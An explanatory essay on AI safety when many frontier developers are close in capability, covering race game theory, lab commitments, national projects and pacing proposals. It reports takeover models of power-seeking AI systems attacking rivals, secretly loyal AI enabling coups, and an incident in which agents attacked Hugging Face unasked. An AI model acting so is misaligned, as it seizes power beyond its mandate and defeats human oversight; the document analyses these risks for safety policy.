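# AI safety work for a world with many comparable developers

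## What changes when many developers are close together

AI safety is research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Many of its technical questions concern one system at a time, such as whether it does what its operator wants and how anyone would know. Testing a model, fixing the problems found and guarding the model against theft all take time, money or capability. Because companies have competitors, how much they can give up for safety depends on their lead, meaning the time by which their capability is ahead of the next developer's.

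Since 2024, the frontier developers, which train models at or near the best current capability (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), have mostly been weeks or months apart. A developer with a one-year lead can stop for six weeks and still be first, but the same pause would use up almost all of a seven-week lead. A safety plan in which one careful leader uses its head start to get things right may therefore depend on a head start that doesn't exist.

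### Companies, states and AI systems

Researchers call a situation "multipolar" when several actors have comparable power. The actors can be companies, states or AI systems, and writers do not always say which.

Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and those in one country answer to the same courts and regulators. States compete for military and economic advantage, with no authority above them to enforce a bargain. When the actors are AI systems, "multipolar" describes an outcome rather than a race: several very powerful systems exist side by side and none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this outcome in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

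Having many AI companies now does not guarantee many superintelligences later, and a simple model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows why. They ask how likely a single superintelligence is to end up shaping the future, given that someone builds at least one AI that plans strategically and seeks power. They call this the polarity problem.

Their model has two AI systems. The system that starts first attacks as soon as it can, and the system that starts later builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers any rival whose defence is not ready. Both systems need the same takeoff time, T, to become able to act at all. The leader then needs an attack time, A, so its attack lands at T + A. The follower starts late by a lag, L, and needs a defence time, D, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves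 one condition. A single system prevails when

A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. If the second developer lags the leader by thirty days, the leader wins, because its attack is ready on day 6 and the defence isn't ready until day 33. If the lag is only two days, the defence is ready on day 5 and both systems survive. But if a defence takes seven days, the leader wins even with no lag. How close two developers are therefore matters only relative to the speed of attack and defence, and a gap of two months, tiny by commercial standards, could be enormous relative to that speed. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that lags run to months while attacks and defences take days, and they arrive at a probability of at least 92 percent that one system prevails.

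The 92 percent figure is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. In the model, the systems also cannot bargain, they act only once, and every attack on an undefended rival succeeds. Two systems that could make binding promises to each other might never fight. These doubts don't undermine the central point that a single AI system could win even when many companies are developing them.

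It is also disputed whether several superintelligences would be better for people than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think so. Suppose each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system then gives humanity one chance in ten, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. With ten systems, the chance of at least one ally is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This calculation assumes the chances are independent, but developers who copy one another's training methods may well all succeed or all fail together. A minority of allies also may not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that prolonged conflict between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, and that if such conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer.

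### How close the developers are

The most useful public measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

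Those figures somewhat exaggerate the turnover. Epoch counts models, not companies, and o1 took the top spot from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so a company can lead for longer than any of its models. Epoch also counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so calling either model the leader is close to arbitrary.

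The top models remained close in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the index at 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.1 led Astra by three points in software engineering. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. That tied it with Fable 5.1, which Epoch now also scored at 166, and put it just behind Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

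In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Google's results in the following weeks count against the second claim. The first may be right, but public rankings cannot settle it because they cover only the models that outsiders can test. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece by Tech Trenches, quotes an October remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that his company held its Mythos model back from February to June and so probably gave up much of a "several-month model lead". If he is right, the gap in early 2026 was wider than the release dates implied. However, Amodei is not a neutral source on his own company's restraint, and his claim is hard to check from public information.

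Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading companies. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average, or eight index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of three months for October 2025. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months. That estimate covers a narrower set of skills than the other two, so the three together don't show that the gap is widening.

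Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the gap between countries is of a similar size. In an undated comparison, Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to stress how close the race is, since a close race makes his delay look like a bigger sacrifice, but Epoch's measurements broadly support his estimate of the Chinese lag.

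### Why closeness creates a problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each can either be cautious and do the safety work, or hurry. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one hurries, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Hurrying also risks a disaster that would hurt both. The risk is zero if both are cautious, 30 percent if one hurries, and 40 percent if both do. These numbers are illustrative.

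In the first case, each developer loses 10 if the disaster happens. Each payoff is the developer's share of the prize minus the risk times 10. For example, a developer that hurries alone gets 9 − 3 = 6. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Disaster costs each developer 10 | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A hurries** | 6, −2 | 1, 1 |

If both developers are cautious, they get 5 each, which they both prefer to the 1 each they get if both hurry. But A does better by hurrying whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by being cautious. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and −2 by being cautious. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 1 each instead of 5.

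Mutual haste is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of choices from which neither developer gains by departing alone. Mutual caution is not an equilibrium because either developer could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by rushing while the other stays cautious. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers already want the better result, but neither that shared wish nor good intentions will get them out of the dilemma.

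Now let the disaster cost each developer 20 and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster costs each developer 20 | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B is cautious, A now does best to be cautious too, because hurrying would bring 3 instead of 5. Mutual caution has become an equilibrium that holds without punishment, since neither developer gains by defecting. But mutual haste is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to hurry loses 5 by holding back and only 3 by hurrying too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these payoffs, caution has the higher expected payoff only for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cautious.

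Hurrying against a cautious rival gains a developer 4 units of the prize and adds 30 percentage points of risk, so caution is the better choice once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 13 units. Hurrying against a hasty rival also gains 4 units but adds only 10 points of risk, because most of the risk is already present. Caution is therefore best against both kinds of rival only when the loss exceeds 40 units.

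The outcome therefore depends on how bad each developer believes a disaster would be, and they may disagree. Suppose A believes the loss would be 20 and B believes it would be 10. B hurries whatever A does. If A knows what B believes, it expects B to hurry and hurries too, because it gets −3 by hurrying and −5 by holding back. One developer that takes the danger lightly is enough to make a more cautious one hurry.

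The tables also show what a lead is worth. Imagine that A is so far ahead that it would take 9 of the prize while being careful and 9.5 by hurrying. Haste now gains it half a point and, even with the lower disaster cost of 10, loses it 3 in added risk. A clear leader can afford caution out of plain self-interest. Near-equals cannot count on that, because between them speed decides who wins. (Dynamic race models, in which developers watch each other and adjust as they go, complicate this picture.)

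Caution may also bring benefits that these payoffs leave out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and give that reason to the companies they turn down, which then take much more interest in the practice. If such benefits were worth more than 1 to a cautious developer, mutual caution would hold even in the first table. Amodei is describing his own company's recruiting, and he grants that the effect is weaker for a company that is not in the lead.

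### Where the views divide

There are five views on what to do about this problem. Some people want a single developer to stay clearly ahead, so that it can take time to be cautious without being overtaken. Advocates of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, want the developers to agree on a slower rate, so that none of them has to be careful alone. A third group would put alignment research first, however many developers there are, arguing that no arrangement between companies helps if none of them knows how to make a powerful system do what its operator wants. A fourth group thinks the interactions between AI systems need their own research, since systems that are each safe alone may do harm together. A fifth group thinks competition and open release protect people better than coordination, which could concentrate power in a few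 hands, so they disagree that rivalry is the danger.

The disagreement is largely about four questions of fact and law. Do near-equal rivals race, or does fear of a shared disaster hold them back? Could one developer check that another is keeping its word? Can competitors legally agree to slow down? Would their restraint last if a capable developer, in China or elsewhere, did not join the agreement?

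## The view that one developer should stay clearly ahead

If only a developer with a clear lead can be cautious without falling behind, one answer is to make sure that one developer has such a lead. Some supporters of this view have a company in mind, and others a project run by one government or several allied ones.

They also argue that one developer is easier to oversee than ten. If each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is 2 percent with one developer and about 18 percent with ten, assuming their risks are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Ten developers also form 45 pairs, and if safety depends on mutual restraint, the developers in each pair need some reason to trust each other. Theft is also easier when ten developers hold equivalent models, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one.

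### A lead as a safety budget

A lead is time that its holder can spend. Suppose a developer is L weeks ahead and stops capability work for P weeks while its rivals carry on as before. Its remaining lead is

L − P.

If a developer with a 13-week lead spends six weeks on security, it still has a seven-week lead. A developer that starts three weeks ahead would finish the same work three weeks behind. On Epoch's index, the median lead since early 2024 has been about seven weeks, and a 13-week lead would be close to the longest, which was 14.

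Safety work uses up a developer's lead only if it slows capability development. A developer with no lead can still do safety research alongside its other work if it has money and staff to spare. In practice, the two kinds of safety work are hard to separate, since researchers and computers assigned to safety are unavailable for building the next model. As Tech Trenches noted, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

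The usable budget is also smaller than L, because a leader doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is. A leader that thinks it is between 4 and 14 weeks ahead, and won't risk being overtaken, can safely use only 4. Its rivals also learn from its products and hire its staff, which shortens the lead even if it never pauses. Weeks used to secure a model before training can't be used to test it afterwards.

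A leader's decision about whether to pause gets harder if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's advances seven weeks later. As research accelerates, those seven weeks represent a much larger difference in capability, so the leader has the most to lose by pausing at the stage when a pause might do the most good.

This plan has a tension in it, because a developer that moves fast to get ahead gives everyone else a reason to hurry. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said he held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because he feared that a release would start an arms race. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT was out. Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months" and that his company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. If he is right, one developer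 bore the loss from a delay that benefited everyone, and the delay lasted only until a rival released its own chatbot.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A runner-up can create a lead for another developer by dropping out. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 charter. The company worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of the company's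 effort to align its incentives with a good outcome.

If three developers were spaced three weeks apart and the second kept the promise to stop and help the leader, the leader's gap to its nearest remaining rival would double to six weeks, and it would gain the second developer's staff and computers. If five developers were within three weeks of one another, one withdrawal might change nothing, since another rival would be just as close. Several projects, including OpenAI's own, could also meet the trigger at once, and the clause has no rule for deciding which should stop. OpenAI would judge whether a competitor shared its values.

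It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious competitor still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the promise no longer held, because the company had left it out of its new principles. The charter that contains the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June.

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic used to promise caution whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, dating from 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer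 paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". "Highly capable" means, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix doesn't specify how many weeks count as a "significant" lead.

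In the appendix, Anthropic also promises that if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can. That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A developer would lose the most by pledging to pause in that situation, and near-equal developers could easily end up in it.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, gives two reasons for the change. Anthropic feared losing its influence over safety if it fell behind. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepted significant responsibility for the change, which he had pushed for inside the company. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the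 right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought the old promise was binding.

The new condition has its own incentive problem. A company that must pause when it has a significant lead has a reason to conclude that its lead is not significant, and it could usually defend that conclusion when scores are as close as those on public rankings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is ahead, and even then may change its mind. Strictly, this is a little unfair, since the promise to match careful competitors also involves delay, but his complaint holds for a close race with a careless rival.

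Anthropic has since softened the point without adding a commitment. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026), and in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Tech Trenches pointed out that by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, it had used that freedom to postpone training its next model. Amodei later put the delay at six weeks or more. The July edition also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its risk report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

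### What holding back Mythos cost

Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models is the best recent case of a company claiming to have used a lead for safety. Constantin (2026) recounts in *I take responsibility* that the company at first let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use the models, and released them generally once stronger safeguards were ready. Replying to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei estimated that the wait used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. The delay was one of nine decisions he listed as commercially costly but good for safety.

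The wait lasted about 17 weeks, from February to June. If each week of waiting used up a week of lead, and the whole wait used up only a "chunk" of the lead, Anthropic must have started more than 17 weeks ahead. That would be longer than any lead on Epoch's index since early 2024. It is possible, since public rankings leave out unreleased models, but the other evidence suggests a smaller gap. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos's results to Epoch's scale and found it narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, after earlier Claude models had been well behind them. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, eight points corresponded to four months, so a three-month lead would be about six points, which few people would call narrow. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether Naam's analysis meant much, while thezvi thought the comparison was probably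 sound.

By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were level on Epoch's index. So any lead Anthropic had in February was gone, or nearly gone, by the time the public could use its best models. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that the delay had a downside, but it doesn't show that the lead was ever several months long.

It is also unclear what kind of lead Anthropic gave up. A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. It could lose its whole market lead and keep much of its research lead. The Mythos delay is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would lose by pausing development, which is what the lead condition concerns.

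Constantin reported that in October Anthropic judged a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to be nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the partners had months to find and fix flaws before attackers could get a comparable tool elsewhere. If a rival had released an equal model in March, Anthropic's wait would have protected almost nobody. This protection also depends on keeping the model from outsiders, and according to Tech Trenches an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

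### A single national or allied project

Leads between countries are longer than leads between companies. Merging all the American frontier developers into one project would therefore lengthen their lead without any technical advance, because the project's nearest rival would be foreign. Epoch puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, or about 30 weeks. The merged project could spend six weeks on security and still be 24 weeks ahead, while a company seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival would have one week left.

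Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought no start-up could manage superintelligence or protect it from Chinese espionage, and he expected the United States government to take charge of the final stage later in the decade. The government might own the project or work through companies, as it does with defence contractors. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave enough time to get safety right.

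In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, citing competition with China. A government that sets up a project to beat a rival may be reluctant to use its lead to proceed more cautiously, however large that lead is.

Other proposals involve several countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei favoured a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of advanced chips, limit its adversaries' access to them and use the resulting advantage to bargain. The coalition would not require companies to merge. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international body to develop the most advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. If the moratorium held, the consortium would have no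 rivals to stay ahead of.

### Power, failure and foreign rivals

The most serious objection is that a single project would give too much power to too few people. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, argued tentatively against centralising, largely for this reason. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar described the mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. AI systems that do the same jobs may not refuse, particularly if someone has secretly trained them to be loyal. Whoever controlled the only project would also control the only systems of that strength. If there were several developers, others could use comparable systems to notice and resist an attempt to seize power.

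Sam Altman has expressed a similar worry. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and calling for "no one to have the ring". He is the chief executive of OpenAI, which a national project might absorb.

Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative could be a private chief executive with the same power and fewer restraints. A government at least has courts, a legislature, elections and a military chain of command bound by law. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would go further and divide control among member states. These are good reasons to prefer a public monopoly to a private one, but they don't show that a monopoly is better than several developers. Courts and legislatures also tend to take months or years to act, and a project could change the balance of power sooner during rapid AI progress. Some protection would have to come from inside the project. Anthropic's industry-wide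 recommendations include controls on insiders that would bind even a company's chief executive.

A single project is also a single point of failure. If its staff wrongly conclude that a system is safe, no other team has a comparable system and might notice the mistake. The problem is worse when a government both builds the system and judges its safety. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), made a related complaint about the regulator in Amodei's proposed legislation. He objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch.

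Supporters of a single project can answer that ten developers are ten points of failure if a disaster at any one of them would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Developers with similar capabilities are also poor backups for one another when they use similar methods and face the same pressure to hurry. A single project could set up competing teams, as the United States did when it founded the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Having several developers is a safeguard if the rest of the world could contain one dangerous system, but otherwise each additional developer adds risk.

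Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief motivating a national project to build superintelligence also makes the project self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, rival states that see the project coming have strong reason to speed up their own work, or even to sabotage the project.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this could use up the gain from merging. If the merged project starts with the 30-week lead but works at 80 percent of its former speed, because competition at home has gone and security rules slow the work, it loses about ten weeks over a year. If China responds by working 25 percent faster, China gains another 13 weeks. The lead falls to about seven weeks, roughly what the leading American company had before the merger. The percentages are illustrative, but neither is extreme.

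Aschenbrenner argues that China will make an all-out effort anyway once its leaders understand what is at stake, so American restraint would not prevent a race. He also thinks a well-guarded project would stop China from stealing American work, which is its best shortcut, and that a clear lead would let the United States offer terms. If China is already going as fast as it can, the 13 weeks drop out of the calculation and the merger looks much better. If China could go faster, announcing a national project would probably make it speed up.

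### What each kind of work must deliver

Whether the world has one leader or many near-equals also affects what safety researchers should work on, for example in information security. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It adds that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their models. A single leader would still need to protect its models from other developers, because everyone behind it has a reason to steal from it.

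| Kind of work | For a single leader | For many near-equals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment research** | A method that works on the leader's own system before the lead runs out. It can be slow and expensive if the lead is long enough. | Methods cheap enough that no developer loses its place by using them, and open enough that the least careful developer can adopt them. |
| **Evaluation** | A reliable judgement of whether the system is safe enough to continue, and an honest estimate of how much lead remains. | Tests that give comparable results at every developer, with enough outside access that rivals believe the results. |
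| **Information security** | Protection against every rival and hostile state, since one theft can end the lead. | Adequate protection at the worst-guarded developer, since a thief can choose among equivalent models. |
| **Governance** | Limits on what the leader can do with its power, and a rule for when it must spend its lead on safety. | A common rule, a way to check compliance, a lawful way to agree on it and a plan for developers who stay outside. |

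## The view that developers should agree on a slower pace

Advocates of pacing think most frontier developers would slow down if they could count on their rivals to do the same, since each would then keep its position relative to the others. On this view, developers already have enough reason to slow down but lack a mechanism for assuring one another that they all will.

What the mechanism must do depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt described earlier, where caution is the best reply to caution, it only has to reassure each developer that the other will be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must also penalize hurrying. Hurrying while the rival is careful raises a developer's payoff from 5 to 6, so any penalty above 1 makes mutual caution stable. But a developer that expects its rival to hurry gains 3 by hurrying too, so only a penalty above 3 would deter it. An agreement therefore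 needs heavier penalties when developers expect others to break it.

### Coordinated pausing

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the general argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem and argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, suffer a lot if none of them does, lose little by cooperating when a rival doesn't, and gain little by not cooperating when others do. A more harmful disaster doesn't improve all five conditions. In the earlier example, doubling the harm made it less attractive to stop cooperating, but it also made it worse to be the only careful developer (−5 instead of −2).

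Four years later, two researchers at GovAI turned the idea into a procedure. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
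4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop deploying the failed model and others like it, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and hold back related research. Participants would also have to stop releasing frontier models openly, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

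The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The first version offers reassurance at best, while the fourth can add a penalty. In the third, the auditor could tell developers about a failure so that they don't have to deal with each other directly. This might ease antitrust problems, the legal obstacle that worried Alaga and Schuett most.

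Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of a "similar" model for later research, but the effect of a pause depends heavily on it. Suppose the leader's model fails a test and the pause lasts six weeks. If a rival seven weeks behind has no similar model yet, it carries on and cuts the gap to one week. If the rival's current model counts as similar, both stop and the gap stays at seven weeks. A narrow definition therefore puts the leader at a disadvantage for being honest, while a broad one halts companies whose models haven't failed any test. The threshold for failing a test is also undecided, though Alaga and Schuett want it high enough that pauses are rare but low enough to catch dangerous models.

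An open letter from the Future of Life Institute had already called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. Under coordinated pausing, by contrast, developers stop only after a test finds a danger. That makes it easier to agree to, but it only works if the tests come early enough and someone reports the results. By default, both depend on goodwill.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

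In July 2026 the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of the frontier companies, asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Slowing down would by then be urgent, but no one would be able to do it without these tools.

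The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate, which is useful in a stag hunt. The statement is only weak evidence that the companies would slow down if they could, because signing required little of the signatories and most of them don't decide what their employers train.

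By September, Amodei wanted progress to slow immediately, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

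He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

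Developers would keep training models at the slower pace. Amodei wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He thought laws would take too long to rely on alone, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

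Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks, as reported in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, wrote that Amodei was right. The first step was the easiest to match because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. The limit on speed comes in the second step, which no company can take alone.

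### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei followed the plan with an outline for American legislation. It has five principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
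2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models, and developers cannot opt out.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. The government paces the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

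He would let the government block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions. He also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas. thezvi quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm.

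The speed limit is the most specific of the five. It would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A wait of this kind has little effect while each new generation of models takes many months to build. It matters more as the work speeds up. Let C be the number of days that a developer needs to build a generation and W the wait before that generation can help with the next. If each generation needs its predecessor's help, the number of generations per year is at most

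365 / (C + W).

If C is 30 days and there is no wait, a developer could build about twelve generations in a year. A 90-day wait would cut that to three. Even if AI systems could build a successor overnight, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. In practice, the wait would slow development by less than this, because older models could keep doing research while the new one was idle.

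It would slow development even less if developers could stay under the threshold. Someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could improve its models in several small steps that each stay below that level. Such steps would be hard to police with public benchmarks because their scores are imprecise.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would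 be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

Altman and Brockman justify the first principle by arguing that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A developer that solved alignment could therefore still have to stop under their proposal, though most pacing proposals would let it continue.

The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

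L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score means better prediction. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. A model that scored about 0.76 (roughly 47 percent) began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (around 50 percent), but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He argues for a limit based on perplexity because tests for particular dangers can only find those that someone has thought of.

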